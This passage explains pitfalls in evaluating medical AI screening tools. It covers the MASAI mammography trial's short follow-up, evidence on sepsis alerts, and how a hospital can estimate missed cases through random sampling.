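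MASAI followed up the women it cleared by counting the cancers that doctors diagnosed before the next screening. This is much better than no follow-up, but it misses cancers that grow too slowly to cause symptoms within two years. The trial's figures suggest there were many of these. With AI support, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, and that drop of 11 could be due to chance. If the two randomly assigned groups had the same number of cancers, at least 420 each, the sensitivity of two radiologists without AI was at most about 62%, not 73.8%. Some of the extra cancers may have been dangerous ones caught early, and others might never have harmed the woman. Two years of follow-up isn't enough to tell which were which.

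Accuracy figures also don't measure whether a tool helps patients. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US government, found no demonstrated effect of sepsis alerts on adults' length of stay or mortality, though the evidence was weak. It also couldn't meaningfully compare the alerts' precision across studies. A study at several hospitals found lower mortality with a different sepsis system, developed at Johns Hopkins University with nurses and intensive-care doctors, but that system differs from Epic's in too many ways to credit a single cause.

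A hospital can estimate how many cases its tool misses without examining everyone. In the example above, it could give the reference test to a random 900 of the 9,000 cleared people and count each case it found as ten missed cases. It would expect to find about 10 cases if the tool's sensitivity were 80%, and about 40 if it were 50%.
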